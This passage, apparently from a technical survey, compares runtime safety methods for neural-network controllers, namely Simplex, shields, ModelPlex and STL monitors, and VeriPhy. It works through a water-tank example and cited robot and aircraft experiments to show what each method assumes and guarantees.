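| After 20,000 retraining updates | 79 | 872 | 49 |
| After 50,000 retraining updates | 43 | 907 | 50 |
| After 71,000 retraining updates | 8 | 970 | 22 |
| After 3 million more updates of ordinary training, without retraining | 78 | 879 | 43 |

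Retraining helped far more than extra ordinary training, probably because it concentrates on states near the switching boundary. But the retrained network still failed in 8 of 1,000 runs, and the obstacles were in the same places during training and testing. The guarantee still comes from the decision module and the baseline controller.

The artificial pancreas, which delivers insulin to people with type 1 diabetes, needs early switching more than the rover does. Delivered insulin cannot be removed, so the baseline can only turn off the pump. A state is recoverable if blood glucose would never fall below 4 millimoles per litre after the pump is turned off. Phan and colleagues deliberately undertrained the network. In simulation, the baseline took over in 250 of the first 400 runs and in none of the remaining 9,600. Tested alone, the original network reached an unrecoverable state in all 1,000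 runs and the retrained network in none. Phan and colleagues attribute this improvement to only 61 updates, which is hard to reconcile with 250 runs that each triggered retraining.

Phan and colleagues also tested whether a network needs to train on its own unrecoverable actions. They trained networks on the inverted pendulum for a million steps. When a network chose an unrecoverable action, some networks learned from the baseline's action instead, while others learned from their own action with a penalty. When tested without protection, every run of the networks trained on the baseline's actions ended in an unrecoverable action, and no run of the penalised networks did. This agrees with the Snake experiments on shields, though both results come from small simulated problems.

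### Checking a plan instead of proving the baseline

Ordinary Simplex needs a verified baseline controller, which may be impossible to provide for a complex nonlinear plant. The Black-Box Simplex Architecture of Mehmood and colleagues removes this requirement. In every cycle, the baseline controller produces a plan that starts with the network's proposed action and continues with the baseline controller's own actions. The decision module simulates the plan and accepts it only if the plant stays safe throughout and would remain safe if the last command were then repeated forever. If it accepts the plan, the module sends the first command to the plant and stores the rest. If it rejects the next plan, it continues with the stored one.

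Suppose the tank is at 7 litres and the network proposes +1. The baseline adds "then 0", and the simulated level rises to 9 and stays there. The module accepts the plan, sends +1 and stores "0 from now on". At level 9 the network proposes +1 again. The plan "+1, then 0" would take the level to 11, so the module rejects it and sends the stored 0. It would do the same if the baseline controller crashed or the simulation took too long. Now suppose the network proposes a harmless flow of +0.2 but a faulty baseline adds +1. The module rejects this plan too, so the tank stays safe but the network's action is blocked unnecessarily.

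Mehmood and colleagues prove that the plant stays safe whatever the two controllers output, provided that a permanently safe plan exists at the start and the module accepts only such plans. They show by induction over the cycles that the module always holds a plan that is safe from the current state. They also prove that the network keeps full control if its commands always leave a safe continuation, the baseline always finds one, and the module always recognises it.

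In one simulation, 12 robots start on a circle and swap sides. The module accepts a plan only if the robots' straight-line paths no longer cross when the plan ends, so that they can then coast forever without colliding. It rejected the proposed plan 10 times. All the robots reached their targets and stayed at least 1.724 units apart, above the required 1.7.

The other case study uses a detailed flight model of the F-16. The advanced controller sends every aircraft straight across a circle, which would make them collide at the centre. The baseline consists of neural networks that approximate ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for drones. Because the original system deals with pairs of aircraft, its networks can fail in larger groups:

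| Aircraft | Closest distance with the networks alone | Closest distance with Black-Box Simplex |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 175 feet | 1,602 feet |
| 4 | 5,342 feet | 1,600 feet |
| 15 | Below the safe distance | 1,500.5 feet |

The module enforced a distance of 1,500 feet between aircraft. With four aircraft, the networks were safe with or without the module, but without it they pushed the aircraft much further off course than necessary. With 15, the aircraft began to fly in a pattern like a roundabout, which nobody had programmed.

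### Several baselines and a region that depends on the situation

A safe region computed at design time has to hold under every condition the plant may meet. For a path-following robot, it has to allow for the sharpest bend even when the path ahead is straight, so it is often smaller than necessary. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, avoid much of this loss by doing the heavy computation offline and assembling the region during operation.

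The delivery robot must stay within 1 metre of its path. Offline, a program first finds a small ellipse of states, close to the path, in which the baseline controller reliably steers the robot back whatever the path's curvature. It then divides the possible curvatures into ranges and the robot's states into cells. For each combination, it computes where the robot could go in the next 3.5 seconds, and keeps the cell if every possible motion stays within the 1-metre limit and enters the ellipse. This takes about 100 minutes for each baseline controller. During operation, the decision module estimates the curvature of the path ahead and uses only the cells that are safe for all the estimated curvatures. The estimate has to be right, and heavy smoothing can make it miss a sharp bend.

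The robot also has two baseline controllers. The slow one drives at 1 metre per second and can recover from more states, and the fast one drives at 1.5 metres per second and usually recovers faster. The network keeps control as long as at least one of them could recover from the predicted state. During a recovery, the module may change from the slow baseline to the fast one once the state is suitable. In simulations with a deliberately faulty advanced controller, the robot was on average 0.44 metres from the path when the module switched, a gain of only a few centimetres over the slow baseline alone (0.41 metres) and the fast baseline alone (0.39 metres).

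All these simulated runs stayed within 1 metre, even though the module looked only one control cycle (0.05 seconds) ahead. With the same look-ahead, the real robot exceeded the limit on every test circle and strayed as far as 11.4 metres from its path. The offline computation had left out effects such as wheel slip and motor delays. Looking 10 cycles ahead still failed in some tests, while 15 cycles kept every deviation below 0.7 metres. Jäger and colleagues then used 12 cycles, a value they had not tried on the circles, to protect a neural network trained to imitate a human driver. In three runs on an urban track, the robot strayed at most 0.41 metres, excluding the start and end of each run, with about one short intervention per run. The offline proof alone did not make the robot safe, and the look-ahead that worked was found by trial and error.

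Jäger and colleagues also describe architectures that extend the recoverable region during operation. When the predicted state lies outside the stored region, the module tries to prove that the baseline could still recover from it. This avoids needless switches, but the proof may not finish in time on a small onboard computer.

### The time an online check takes

Checking whether a state lies in an ellipsoid needs only a handful of multiplications, about 20 for the pendulum's four variables. Other checks take longer:

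| Check | Computing time | Length of a control cycle |
|---|---|---|
| Jäger and colleagues: look up the predicted state in the assembled region | 0.028 ms on average, 4.13 ms at worst | 50 ms |
| Mehmood and colleagues: all states that 7 robots could reach, with sensor error | About 1.5 ms | 300 ms |
| Mehmood and colleagues: the same, with disturbances at every step | About 2 ms | 300 ms |
| Mehmood and colleagues: simulation of one F-16 | About 1/55 of the flight time it covers | 2 s |

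Jäger and colleagues timed 81,749 decisions. The slowest took almost 150 times as long as the average, but still less than a tenth of the cycle. Jäger and colleagues call for a formal timing analysis, since their measurements don't prove that no decision could take longer.

In 2 seconds, one laptop can simulate only about 7 seconds of flight for 15 F-16s if the program handles them one after another. A plan that turns the whole group onto separating courses would probably last much longer than that, so a real fleet would need faster code or parallel computers. A late check would not endanger the aircraft, because they would continue on the stored plan, a fallback that online shielding does not have. But if every check were late, the advanced controller would never be used.

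## What must each method assume about the plant, and what happens when the assumption fails?

The delivery robot of Jäger and colleagues strayed far from its path because the offline computation left out some of the real robot's physics. Any check that looks ahead can fail this way, since it uses a model to predict what the plant will do next. The methods differ in what the model must contain and in whether anything reveals that the model is wrong.

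### What each method takes for granted

A ModelPlex monitor depends on differential equations that model the plant. Leaving the constants in these equations as symbols helps an engineer who does not yet know their values, but it does not account for effects the equations omit. For example, no values of m and ε make x′ = f describe a tank with a leaking inlet valve.

A plain STL monitor uses no model of the plant. It needs only a sensor for each quantity in the formula and readings frequent enough to catch a brief violation. Monitors that look ahead also need either an exact equation for the plant or calibration runs that resemble the next run.

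A shield needs only the conservative abstraction that Alshiekh and colleagues require, which an engineer can build without knowing the plant well. A probabilistic shield also needs the probability of each move. An abstraction that allows moves the plant cannot make is still safe. Estimated probabilities can be too high or too low, and underestimating the probability of a harmful move makes a dangerous action look acceptable.

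Simplex needs a model of how the plant moves under the baseline controller, and usually a model of what one action of the network can do within a cycle. Hobbs and colleagues stress that the existence, size and shape of a safe set depend on the controller and the actuator limits. A worn brake therefore changes the recoverable region even if the software is unchanged.

| Method | Model of the plant | Timing | Actuators and sensors |
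|---|---|---|---|
| ModelPlex | Differential equations, with symbols for constants | At most ε between control cycles | Exact, unless the model includes error bounds |
| Plain STL monitor | None | Readings close enough together to catch a violation | The sensor measures what the formula mentions |
| STL monitor with feasible sets | An exact equation for the next state | Fixed steps | Exact |
| Shield | A finite abstraction that allows everything the plant can do | One decision per step, ready in time | The sensors identify the right cell, and the actuators carry out the chosen action |
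| Probabilistic shield | The probability of each possible move | As for a shield | As for a shield |
| Simplex | The plant's motion under the baseline controller, and the effect of one action by the network | The decision module runs in every cycle | The actuators deliver what the baseline demands |

### Errors in the clock, the valves and the gauge

Mitsch and Platzer show how to include small errors of this kind in the tank's model. They allow the gauge to be wrong by up to u litres and the clock that wakes the controller to run slow, at no less than 1 − c times the true rate. The water may flow in at up to d times the commanded rate. With x_s for the measured level, the upper limit on the flow becomes

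f ≤ (m − x_s − u)(1 − c) / (d·ε)

Suppose the gauge may be off by 0.1 litres, the clock may run 5% slow and the valve may deliver 10% too much. At a reading of 9, the limit is 0.9 × 0.95 / (1.1 × 2), or about 0.39, compared with 0.5 in the ideal model. Together, the three errors reduce the permitted flow by about a fifth.

The form of the error matters as well as its size. This model multiplies the commanded flow by d, so it predicts no inflow when the controller commands 0. It therefore doesn't cover a worn valve that drips whatever the command, even slowly. At a level of 9.8, allowing only for the valve's 10% error limits the commanded flow to about 0.09. At that limit, with an additional drip of 0.1 litres a second, the tank would reach almost 10.2.

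### The tank with an unmodelled inflow

The ideal model no longer holds if the inlet starts leaking an extra 0.1 litres a second into the tank when the level is 9 litres. If the network then proposes a flow of 0.5 litres a second and the next cycle comes after the full 2 seconds, the real level will be 9 + 2 × 0.6 = 10.2 litres.

| Check | At 9 litres, before the action | 2 seconds later |
|---|---|---|
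| Controller monitor | Accepts 0.5, which is exactly its limit | Permits only draining |
| Model monitor | Has nothing to compare yet | Raises an alarm, because the model predicts 10 litres and the gauge reads 10.2 |
| Prediction monitor with a bound of 0.1 | Rejects 0.5, because its limit is 0.4 | The tank has not overflowed |
| STL monitor for "at most 10 litres" | Robustness +1, no alarm | Robustness −0.2, alarm |
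| Shield with flows −1, 0 and +1 | Offers only −1 and 0 | With flow 0 the level is 9.2, and the shield still offers −1 and 0 |
| Simplex, simulating one cycle | Accepts 0.5 | Switches to the baseline, because 10.2 is outside the recoverable region |

The alarms at 10.2 litres require a gauge that can read above the brim. A gauge that stops at 10 would prevent both alarms, including the model monitor's, because the model predicts a level of exactly 10. If the leak had begun when the tank held 6 litres, the model monitor would have detected it at the next reading, long before any danger. The STL monitor would not have raised an alarm then, because the requirement still held.

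Mitsch and Platzer simulated a similar case with a tank of capacity 1 and a control cycle of 2 seconds. After 4 seconds the controller monitor blocked an unsafe command. Between 12 and 14 seconds an extra inflow of 0.05 entered the tank. The controller monitor did not detect it, but the model monitor did at 14 seconds. The fallback kept the tank safe, but only because the disturbance was small and the tank still had room.

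Mitsch and Platzer's 2018 study explains why the two cases differ. A fallback can always replace a bad command, because the command has not yet reached the valves. For a departure from the model, they prove recovery only if the fallback takes over where the departure begins, but the model monitor detects the departure only at the next measurement.

The shield avoids an overflow in the first cycle only because its list of flows is short. It still allows a flow of 0 anywhere in the top cell. If the network keeps choosing 0, the level rises by 0.2 litres per cycle and reaches the brim after 10 seconds. At 7.9 litres the shield allows +1, which takes the tank to 10.1 litres in a single cycle. A Black-Box Simplex module that has stored the plan "0 from now on" fails as slowly as the shield, because the plan was safe only in the simulation.

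A shield that follows its safety game exactly can also stop blocking unsafe actions once the plant violates the abstraction. If the level rises from 8.9 to 9.1 under a flow of 0, the plant has changed cells in a way the abstraction forbids. The game counts this as a win for the controller, so the shield would allow every action from then on. An engineer should therefore treat a forbidden change of cell as an alarm, which would give the shield a coarse version of the model monitor. A Simplex module could likewise compare its simulated level with the next reading.

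### Planning for a bounded disturbance

The prediction monitor avoids the overflow because it uses a given bound on the disturbance. Mitsch and Platzer point out that every method needs such a bound, because safety between two readings can't be guaranteed if the real system may depart from the model by any amount in that time. Hobbs and colleagues likewise recommend a model that allows a range of behaviour instead of a single predicted path.

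The fallback must also account for the leak. In the ideal tank, closing the valves is safe at every level, but with the leak a full tank overflows unless the controller drains at least 0.1 litres a second. If the prediction monitor rejects a command and the fallback sets the flow to 0, the tank may still overflow. If the leak exceeded 1 litre a second, it would exceed the outlet's capacity, and no controller could prevent an overflow.

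For the shield, the engineer adds an inflow of 0 to 0.1 to the abstraction and solves the game again. A flow of +1 can now make the tank overflow from the 7-to-8-litre cell, and a flow of 0 can do so from the top cell. The new shield therefore allows +1 only below 7 litres and 0 only below 9. A leak that adds 0.2 litres per cycle lowers each threshold by a full litre because the abstraction divides the level into one-litre cells. Corsi and colleagues include bounded disturbances in their robot model, so their guarantee covers those disturbances.

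In a Simplex system, the disturbance affects both parts of the design. The one-cycle simulation must use the worst inflow, which gives the same limit of 0.4 as the prediction monitor. The recoverable region must also survive the disturbance while the baseline is in control. Consider again the mass whose baseline controller accelerates it by −x − v, and suppose a gust adds an acceleration w. The function V then changes at the rate

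−0.2x² − 2v² + w(0.2x + 2.2v)

The last term can be positive, but the first two terms outweigh it everywhere on the edge of the ellipse V = 1 as long as w stays between about −0.37 and 0.37. The baseline therefore tolerates gusts up to that size without a redesign. Stronger gusts can push the mass out of the ellipse, and the engineer then needs a stronger controller or a different region.

All these remedies replace an unknown disturbance with an assumed limit on it. A generous limit makes the check more restrictive, even when the valve is sound. If the limit is too tight, the actual disturbance can exceed it, and the assumption fails again.

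### Learning which model is right

An alternative is to start with several models and use measurements to rule out the wrong ones. *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning* (Fulton and Platzer, 2019) gives each candidate model its own safety proof, controller monitor and model monitor. After every action, the algorithm discards the candidates whose model monitor rejects the observed change. The learner can then choose only actions accepted by the controller monitors of all remaining candidates.

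Suppose the tank has three candidates, with leaks into it of 0, 0.1 and 0.2 litres a second. At 9 litres their limits on the flow are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3, so the learner may choose at most 0.3. At a flow of 0.3, the candidates predict levels of 9.6, 9.8 and 10 after 2 seconds. The gauge reads 9.8, which leaves only the middle candidate. The limit at this level is now 0. If the largest leak were still a candidate, the controller would have to drain the tank. The check becomes less cautious as readings rule out candidates.

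Fulton and Platzer prove that the system stays safe if one of the candidate models is accurate. They also prove that the algorithm eventually eliminates the wrong candidates, with probability 1, if in every state some safe action would expose each of them. A variant of the algorithm favours such actions. In the tank example, any flow exposes a wrong leak value. But in their cruise control example, an unknown factor p multiplies the car's acceleration, so driving without accelerating or braking gives no information about p.

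The algorithm was tested on a simulation of this cruise control. In each of 1,000 training episodes, the simulator picked a new value of p and held it constant. The algorithm caused no crashes and collected much more reward than an earlier method built on a single model, which caused 204 crashes. The comparison shows that a set of candidate models helps when it includes the correct one, but the experiment did not cover the case where the correct one is missing.

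In the tank example, if the candidates have leaks of 0 and 0.05 but the real leak is 0.1, the algorithm permits a flow of 0.45 at 9 litres, and the tank reaches 10.1. This measurement rules out both candidates. The published algorithm then allows every action, because no monitor remains to reject one. An implementation should switch to the fallback instead.

A leak that starts halfway through a run causes the same trouble. By then the measurements have ruled out the candidate model that includes the leak, and discarded candidates are not reconsidered. Fulton and Platzer restore the full set of candidates when a car moves from one subtask to the next, such as from an intersection to a crosswalk with a pedestrian. But a valve can fail at any moment, so a single candidate has to cover every leak size from zero to some maximum.

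To produce the candidate models, Fulton and Platzer provide transformations that change a model and repair its proof at the same time. One adds a disturbance to the equations, and another turns a stationary obstacle into one that moves in a circle. Another constructs linear equations, a controller and a proof from recorded data alone. These steps run before the system goes into operation because proving takes too long to do within a control cycle.

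### Shields that adapt

Corsi and colleagues survey shields that update themselves as the probabilities in their model become known. Their own dynamic shield adapts only to new obstacles, and its model of the robot's motion stays fixed. The online shield of Könighofer and colleagues can handle a map that was unknown at design time, but it still needs a description of how the other agents may move.

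Estimated probabilities are least reliable for rare events. If a valve has worked without a leak for 1,000 control cycles, the observed frequency of leaks is zero, and a shield that used this number would treat a leak as impossible. But 1,000 clean cycles are also compatible with a 0.3% chance of a leak per cycle, which at one cycle every 2 seconds would mean about five leaks an hour. An engineer can enter this upper estimate instead, which makes the shield stricter.

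If nobody can write down a model of the plant, a program can try to infer one. In 2022 Masaki Waga and co-workers proposed a shield for such black-box environments, which learns a finite automaton from the agent's runs during training. The shield reduces violations but cannot rule them out, because the automaton starts out almost empty and describes only behaviour seen in those runs. The approach suits training in a simulator, where an accident does little harm. For a real tank, even a crude conservative abstraction offers more protection at the start.

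### Where the state comes from

The checks so far rely on measuring the plant's state, at least to within a small error. Often the quantity that matters most cannot be measured. The tank, for example, has a gauge for the level but none for the leak. Mitsch and Platzer call such systems partially observable, and their monitors use changes in the measured quantities to draw conclusions about the hidden one. For actuators, they assume that the physical effect stays constant during each cycle but may differ from the command by up to a fixed amount Δ.

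Measurement error can hide the leak from a monitor that compares only neighbouring readings. Suppose the gauge can be off by up to 0.1 litres and reads 9, 9.2 and then 9.4 while the controller holds the flow at 0. Neighbouring readings differ by 0.2, which gauge error alone could explain, so this monitor would never raise an alarm. A monitor that carries the possible true levels forward from one reading to the next would detect the leak. The first reading puts the level between 8.9 and 9.1, and the second puts it between 9.1 and 9.3, so without a leak the level must be exactly 9.1. The third reading requires a level of at least 9.3, which is a contradiction, so the monitor raises an alarm after 4 seconds.

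A neural controller may receive only a camera image, which a check on positions and speeds cannot use directly. Earlier methods, such as the shield for the submarine game, read positions from the simulator instead. Hunt, Fulton and colleagues (2020), in *Verifiably Safe Exploration for End-to-End Reinforcement Learning*, train a separate detector to locate the objects that matter for safety. They need only one picture of each object and one of the background. A program pastes the objects onto the background in many positions and orientations, and a small neural network learns from these images to find the objects' centres.

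During training and operation, the detector passes the object positions it finds to a controller monitor derived from a dL proof. The controlling network still sees the whole image, so it can pursue rewards that depend on objects the detector does not recognize. If the monitor rejects an action, the system picks one of the safe actions at random.

The safety condition must allow for the detector's errors. In an example from Hunt and colleagues, a point must stop before it reaches an obstacle. If each of the two positions may be wrong by up to ε/2, the distance between them may be wrong by up to ε. (Here ε is the perception error, not the length of a cycle.) A vehicle travelling at 10 metres per second, with a controller that decides every half second, covers 5 metres if it coasts for one more cycle. Braking at 5 metres per second squared, it then needs another 10 metres to stop, for a total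 of 15. If the measured distance may be off by 1 metre, the monitor must require 16 metres.

Hunt and colleagues prove that the system remains safe during learning under four assumptions:

- The detector's position error never exceeds a known bound.
- The initial state is safe, and a safe action always remains available.
- The model of the plant covers everything that the objects can do.
- The model of the controller covers the effects of the agent's actions.

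They also prove that a learning algorithm that would find the best policy without the monitor finds the best safe policy with it.

The method was tested in four simulated environments, including cruise control and a game in which the agent collects one kind of symbol and avoids another, and the system never reached an unsafe state. It earned about as much reward as an unprotected learner, or more, when the reward agreed with safety. When the most rewarding behaviour was unsafe, it earned only the reward that it could collect safely.

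The bound on the detector's error is a strong assumption outside scenes as simple as those of Hunt and colleagues, though they consider their assumptions mild. Objects in their environments look much the same in every frame, while a camera on a road has to cope with rain, glare and partly hidden pedestrians. If the detector misses a pedestrian entirely, there is no position error for the bound to limit. The theorem also applies to detected positions, so it protects the real objects only as far as the margin in the safety condition covers the difference between detected and real positions.

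A model monitor could catch some of these errors. If the detector places a car 30 metres from its position a tenth of a second earlier, the monitor would reject the pair of states because no real car can move that fast. It would not catch a detector that places the car 3 metres too far away in every frame, because the detected car still moves like a real one.

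## What exactly does each method guarantee?

Most guarantees about what a system will do next depend on a correct model of the plant. A plain STL monitor needs no model, and ModelPlex's model monitor checks its model against measurements instead of assuming the plant follows it. The guarantees also depend on other conditions, such as the initial state, the results of earlier checks and the software that runs the checks. Stating each guarantee as a theorem makes these conditions explicit.

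### The ModelPlex theorems

Mitsch and Platzer prove one theorem for each of their three monitors. All three theorems assume that somebody has proved the model safe in dL, using an invariant J.

The model monitor guarantees that the current state is safe and satisfies J, provided that the first measurement satisfies the model's starting condition and every pair of consecutive measurements since then has passed. For each pair that passes, some run of the model leads from the earlier measurement to the later one. These runs join into a single run because the model may repeat its cycle any number of times. All the measurements so far therefore lie on one run from a permitted starting state, and the safety proof covers every such run. Quantities outside the model, such as the water's temperature, may change freely.

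The controller monitor guarantees that J holds until the next cycle if J holds just before the decision, the proposed action passes, and the plant follows the model. A passing action is one the verified controller could have chosen, and the safety proof shows that every such choice preserves J.

The controller monitor does not check the first of these conditions, that J holds in the current state. The car that brakes at 1 metre per second squared has the invariant v² ≤ 2d, and its envelope permits full braking in every state. If the car is 10 metres from the wall and travelling at 10 metres per second, v² is 100 and 2d is 20, so the invariant is false. Full braking still passes the controller monitor in every cycle, and the car hits the wall at almost 9 metres per second. The model monitor's theorem establishes J for the current state. If the model monitor has raised an alarm, or nobody runs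 it, a pass from the controller monitor guarantees nothing.

The prediction monitor's theorem also assumes that J holds beforehand. The guarantee then covers every moment until the next cycle, even if a disturbance of up to δ acts on the plant.

### The verdict on a recording

An STL monitor guarantees that the sign of a finished recording's robustness correctly shows whether the recording satisfies the formula. This theorem requires no model of the system and no invariant. The proof is by induction on the structure of the formula, starting from its comparisons.

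For an unfinished recording, the rules of Deshmukh and colleagues can give too wide a range of possible final robustness values when a formula mentions the same unknown reading twice, although they state that the range is exact. Take the trivial formula "x ≤ 10 or x > 10", where x is the next level and may lie anywhere from 0 to 12. The first half has a robustness between −2 and 10 and the second between −10 and 2, so the rules give −2 to 10 for the whole formula. Its true robustness is the distance between x and 10, which is never negative. A verdict based on too wide a range is still correct, but it may come later than necessary.

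The theorem also applies to the recorded level, which can differ from the actual level between readings. Deshmukh and colleagues treat each reading as constant until the next one arrives. If two readings taken 2 seconds apart are both 9.5, and the level can change by at most 1 litre a second, it may have risen to 10.5 and fallen back in between. In general, the peak between two such readings can be 1 litre above their average, so an engineer who wants to guarantee that the level never exceeds 10 has to require an average of at most 9. This guarantee again needs a small assumption about the plant, namely a limit on how fast the level can change.

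### Shields and the traces they cover

Alshiekh and colleagues prove that, for any learner, every sequence of states and actions that the plant, learner and shield can produce together satisfies the safety requirement. The theorem assumes that the abstraction allows everything the plant does and that the system starts inside the winning region.

The proof shows that the safety game never leaves the winning region, because the shield blocks every action that could lead out of it. The shield always has an action to allow, since every position in the region has a safe one. The requirement can therefore be broken only after the plant has departed from the abstraction.

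For probabilistic shields, the guarantee depends on the kind of shield. Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018), who proposed the relative threshold δ described earlier, prove in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* that their shield never removes the safest action, so the lowest achievable risk from each state is the same with or without the shield. This does not limit the risk the agent actually takes. With δ = 0.5, the shield lets the agent move from a state where the lowest achievable risk is 1% to one where it is 2%, and then to one where it is 4%. Six such moves raise the lowest achievable risk from 1% to 64%, and the shield allows all of them.

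In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) limit the risk of the whole run by giving the agent a violation budget. At the start, the budget equals the permitted probability of a violation, say 5%. After each action, the method assigns a budget to each possible next state, which must be at least the lowest risk achievable from that state. The expected new budget must not exceed the old one.

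Suppose the agent has a risk budget of 5%, and an action leads with probability at most 10% to a state where the lowest achievable risk is 30%. This outcome uses up 0.1 × 0.3 = 3% of the budget. The remaining 2% goes to the other outcome, which has a probability of at least 90%, so the agent continues there with a budget of 2% / 0.9 ≈ 2.2%. A state that breaks the requirement needs a budget of 100%. Since the expected budget never rises above 5%, the probability of ending in such a state cannot exceed 5%.

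The same group's earlier *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* required the exact probabilities. The new shield accepts a set of possible probabilities for each action and plans for the worst of them. When a program estimates these sets from samples, the guarantee holds with a stated confidence, for instance 99% confidence that the probability of a violation is at most 5%. As samples accumulate, the sets shrink and the shield becomes less restrictive.

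*ProSh* (2025) uses a learned estimate of the risk instead of a model of the plant, so its guarantee depends on how accurate that estimate is. Its theory focuses on deterministic environments.

### Staying inside the recoverable region

Simplex guarantees that the plant never leaves the recoverable region if three conditions hold. The plant must start in the region, the baseline controller must keep it there, and the decision module must switch to the baseline whenever the network's action could take the plant out before the next cycle. The proof is by induction on cycles. If the plant is in the region at the start of a cycle, it stays there until the next one, by the third condition if the module passes the network's action and by the second if the baseline acts.

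The module has to check the whole motion during the cycle. The tank's level changes at a constant rate under a constant flow, so checking both ends is enough. A car that swerves out of its lane and back, however, would pass a check of the end points alone. The Black-Box Simplex theorem of Mehmood and colleagues uses a model that advances in steps, and it guarantees safety only at those steps. The designer therefore has to choose steps short enough, or margins wide enough, to keep the state safe between them.

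### Five points of comparison

| Check | Past or future | How long | Between measurements | Properties | Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model monitor | Past | All cycles so far | Not covered | Limits on the state | Certain |
| Controller monitor | Future | Until the next cycle | Covered if the plant follows the model | Limits on the state | Certain |
| Prediction monitor | Future | Until the next cycle | Covered for disturbances up to δ | Limits on the state | Certain |
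| STL monitor | Past | The recording so far | Covered only with a limit on the rate of change | Limits, sequences and deadlines | Certain |
| Shield | Future | Unlimited | Covered only if the abstraction includes the motion within a step | Limits and sequences, with time counted in steps | Certain |
| Shield with a violation budget | Future | Unlimited | As for a shield | As for a shield | A limit on the probability |
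| Simplex | Future | Unlimited | Covered if the module checks the whole motion | Limits on the state | Certain |

The controller monitor's guarantee lasts for only one cycle, but each pass renews it. The system stays safe as long as both this monitor and the model monitor pass in every cycle. STL monitors that look ahead, using an exact model or a forecast, can also evaluate future behavior.

### Rules with deadlines

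ModelPlex and Simplex guarantee conditions on the current state, but a clock variable can turn some timed rules into such conditions. For example, a rule may require the inlet valve to stay open for at least three seconds. The engineer adds a clock c with c′ = 1, has the controller reset it to 0 when it opens the valve, and permits closing only if c ≥ 3. Another variable records the clock's value whenever the valve closes. The rule is then that this recorded value is never below 3, which the prover can handle like a limit on the water level.

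The response rule works in a similar way. It requires the level to return to 8.2 litres or less within 4 seconds of exceeding 8.5. A clock starts when the controller first reads a level above 8.5 and stops when the level is back at 8.2. Since the controller may notice the rise up to 2 seconds late, the clock must never exceed 2 seconds in the model. A rule that demands a grant exactly 5 seconds after every request is harder because each pending request needs its own clock, and without a minimum gap between requests, no fixed number of clocks is enough.

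If a rule says that the tank eventually reaches 8 litres but sets no deadline, a monitor can confirm it once the tank reaches that level. The monitor can never report a violation, because the tank could still reach 8 litres later. For the same reason, "the valve eventually opens" is not a safety formula. One bad reading violates an "always" rule, but no finite recording can confirm it. If the rule is that the tank keeps returning to 8 litres forever, a finite recording can neither confirm it nor show a violation. Adding a 60-second deadline to the first rule guarantees a verdict within 60 seconds.

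The enforcing methods do not guarantee progress either. A network that always chooses a flow of 0 passes the tank's controller monitor in every cycle, and the tank never fills. A Lyapunov function can prove that a Simplex baseline brings the plant to rest, but the proof does not cover the network.

### A safe action has to exist

A safety theorem in dL covers every run of the model, so it also holds for a model that has no runs. Suppose an engineer misplaces a minus sign in the tank's test and writes f ≤ −(m − x)/ε. The prover still accepts the safety proof, because no permitted flow raises the level. But when the tank holds less than 8 litres, this inequality requires a flow lower than −1, which the other half of the test forbids. The monitor would then reject everything the network proposes, and the verified envelope would contain no fallback.

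*VeriPhy* (Bohrer, Tan and colleagues, 2018) rules this out by requiring a further proof that the fallback's action passes the controller monitor in every state that satisfies the invariant. For the correct tank model, a flow of 0 passes the monitor because (m − x)/ε is never negative when x is at most m.

Most other enforcing methods also need a similar condition to hold at the start. If the starting position lies outside the winning region, no shield exists, and the designer learns this before the system runs. Black-Box Simplex needs an initial plan that keeps the system safe forever. A violation budget must be at least the lowest achievable risk from the starting state. The relative threshold of Jansen and colleagues has no such requirement, but it also doesn't set a fixed limit on the risk.

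### From a proved model to machine code

All these theorems are about mathematical objects, but the check is a program running on a processor with limited precision. VeriPhy is a chain of tools that connects the two with proofs.

Bohrer and colleagues illustrate it with a ground robot that must not hit obstacles. Its controller sets the speed v directly, up to a maximum V. It may always stop, and it may drive if the distance d to the nearest obstacle is at least εV, the furthest the robot can travel in one cycle. The core of the controller monitor is

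(d ≥ εV ∧ 0 ≤ v⁺ ≤ V) ∨ v⁺ = 0

where "∨" means "or". VeriPhy builds the program in three steps:

1. **The sandbox.** The theorem prover KeYmaera X constructs a hybrid program that reads the sensors, asks the untrusted controller for an action, replaces it with the fallback if the monitor rejects it, and then checks the plant's response. A proof shows that this program is safe.
2. **The arithmetic.** The program again computes with an interval for each number, here with 32-bit integers as its ends. A comparison can then come out true, false or unknown. For an unknown result, the controller monitor uses the fallback and the monitor for the plant raises an alarm. A second theorem prover, Isabelle/HOL, establishes that any definite result agrees with real arithmetic.
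3. **The code.** A program in the language CakeML carries out the sandbox, and a compiler that is itself proved correct translates it into machine code. Bohrer and colleagues verify the program in a third prover, HOL4.

The monitor for the plant is looser than the tank's exact equation. It requires d⁺ ≥ v(ε − t⁺) instead of d⁺ = d − v·t⁺, which means that enough distance must remain to keep driving until the end of the cycle. At 25 centimetres a second, with 0.12 seconds left, the robot needs 3 centimetres. The monitor raises no alarm if the robot drives a little too slowly or an obstacle moves away.

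The final theorem covers three outcomes. If the initial conditions do not hold, the program does not start the robot. If the program runs until somebody stops it, the robot stays safe throughout. If the plant monitor fails, the program leaves its control loop and reports an error, and the guarantee ends. The guarantee can also end if the program runs out of memory.

The guarantee still relies on the cores of Isabelle/HOL and HOL4, a handwritten parser and translation between these two provers, and the software that solves the arithmetic. It also requires that the drivers report the true sensor values and carry out the commands, and that the untrusted controller cannot write into the sandbox's memory. The memory condition matters for a neural network because it usually comes with a large software library. KeYmaera X needs almost no trust because a separate verified checker repeats its proofs,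 which takes 6.5 seconds for the robot.

### Tests on a robot

Bohrer and colleagues ran the program on a small two-wheeled robot with a Raspberry Pi computer and a laser distance sensor, which can be off by 3 centimetres. A control cycle took 180 to 220 milliseconds, mostly because of the sensor's Python driver. The robot started 75 centimetres from an obstacle and drove towards it at 10 to 25 centimetres a second.

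The robot ran with two untrusted controllers, one correct and one that jumped to full speed near the obstacle. The correct one never triggered the controller monitor. With the faulty one, the fallback took over at about 4.6 centimetres from the obstacle and the robot stopped at about 2.6 centimetres. When the obstacle moved away, the robot followed it, and when the obstacle approached, the robot stopped in time.

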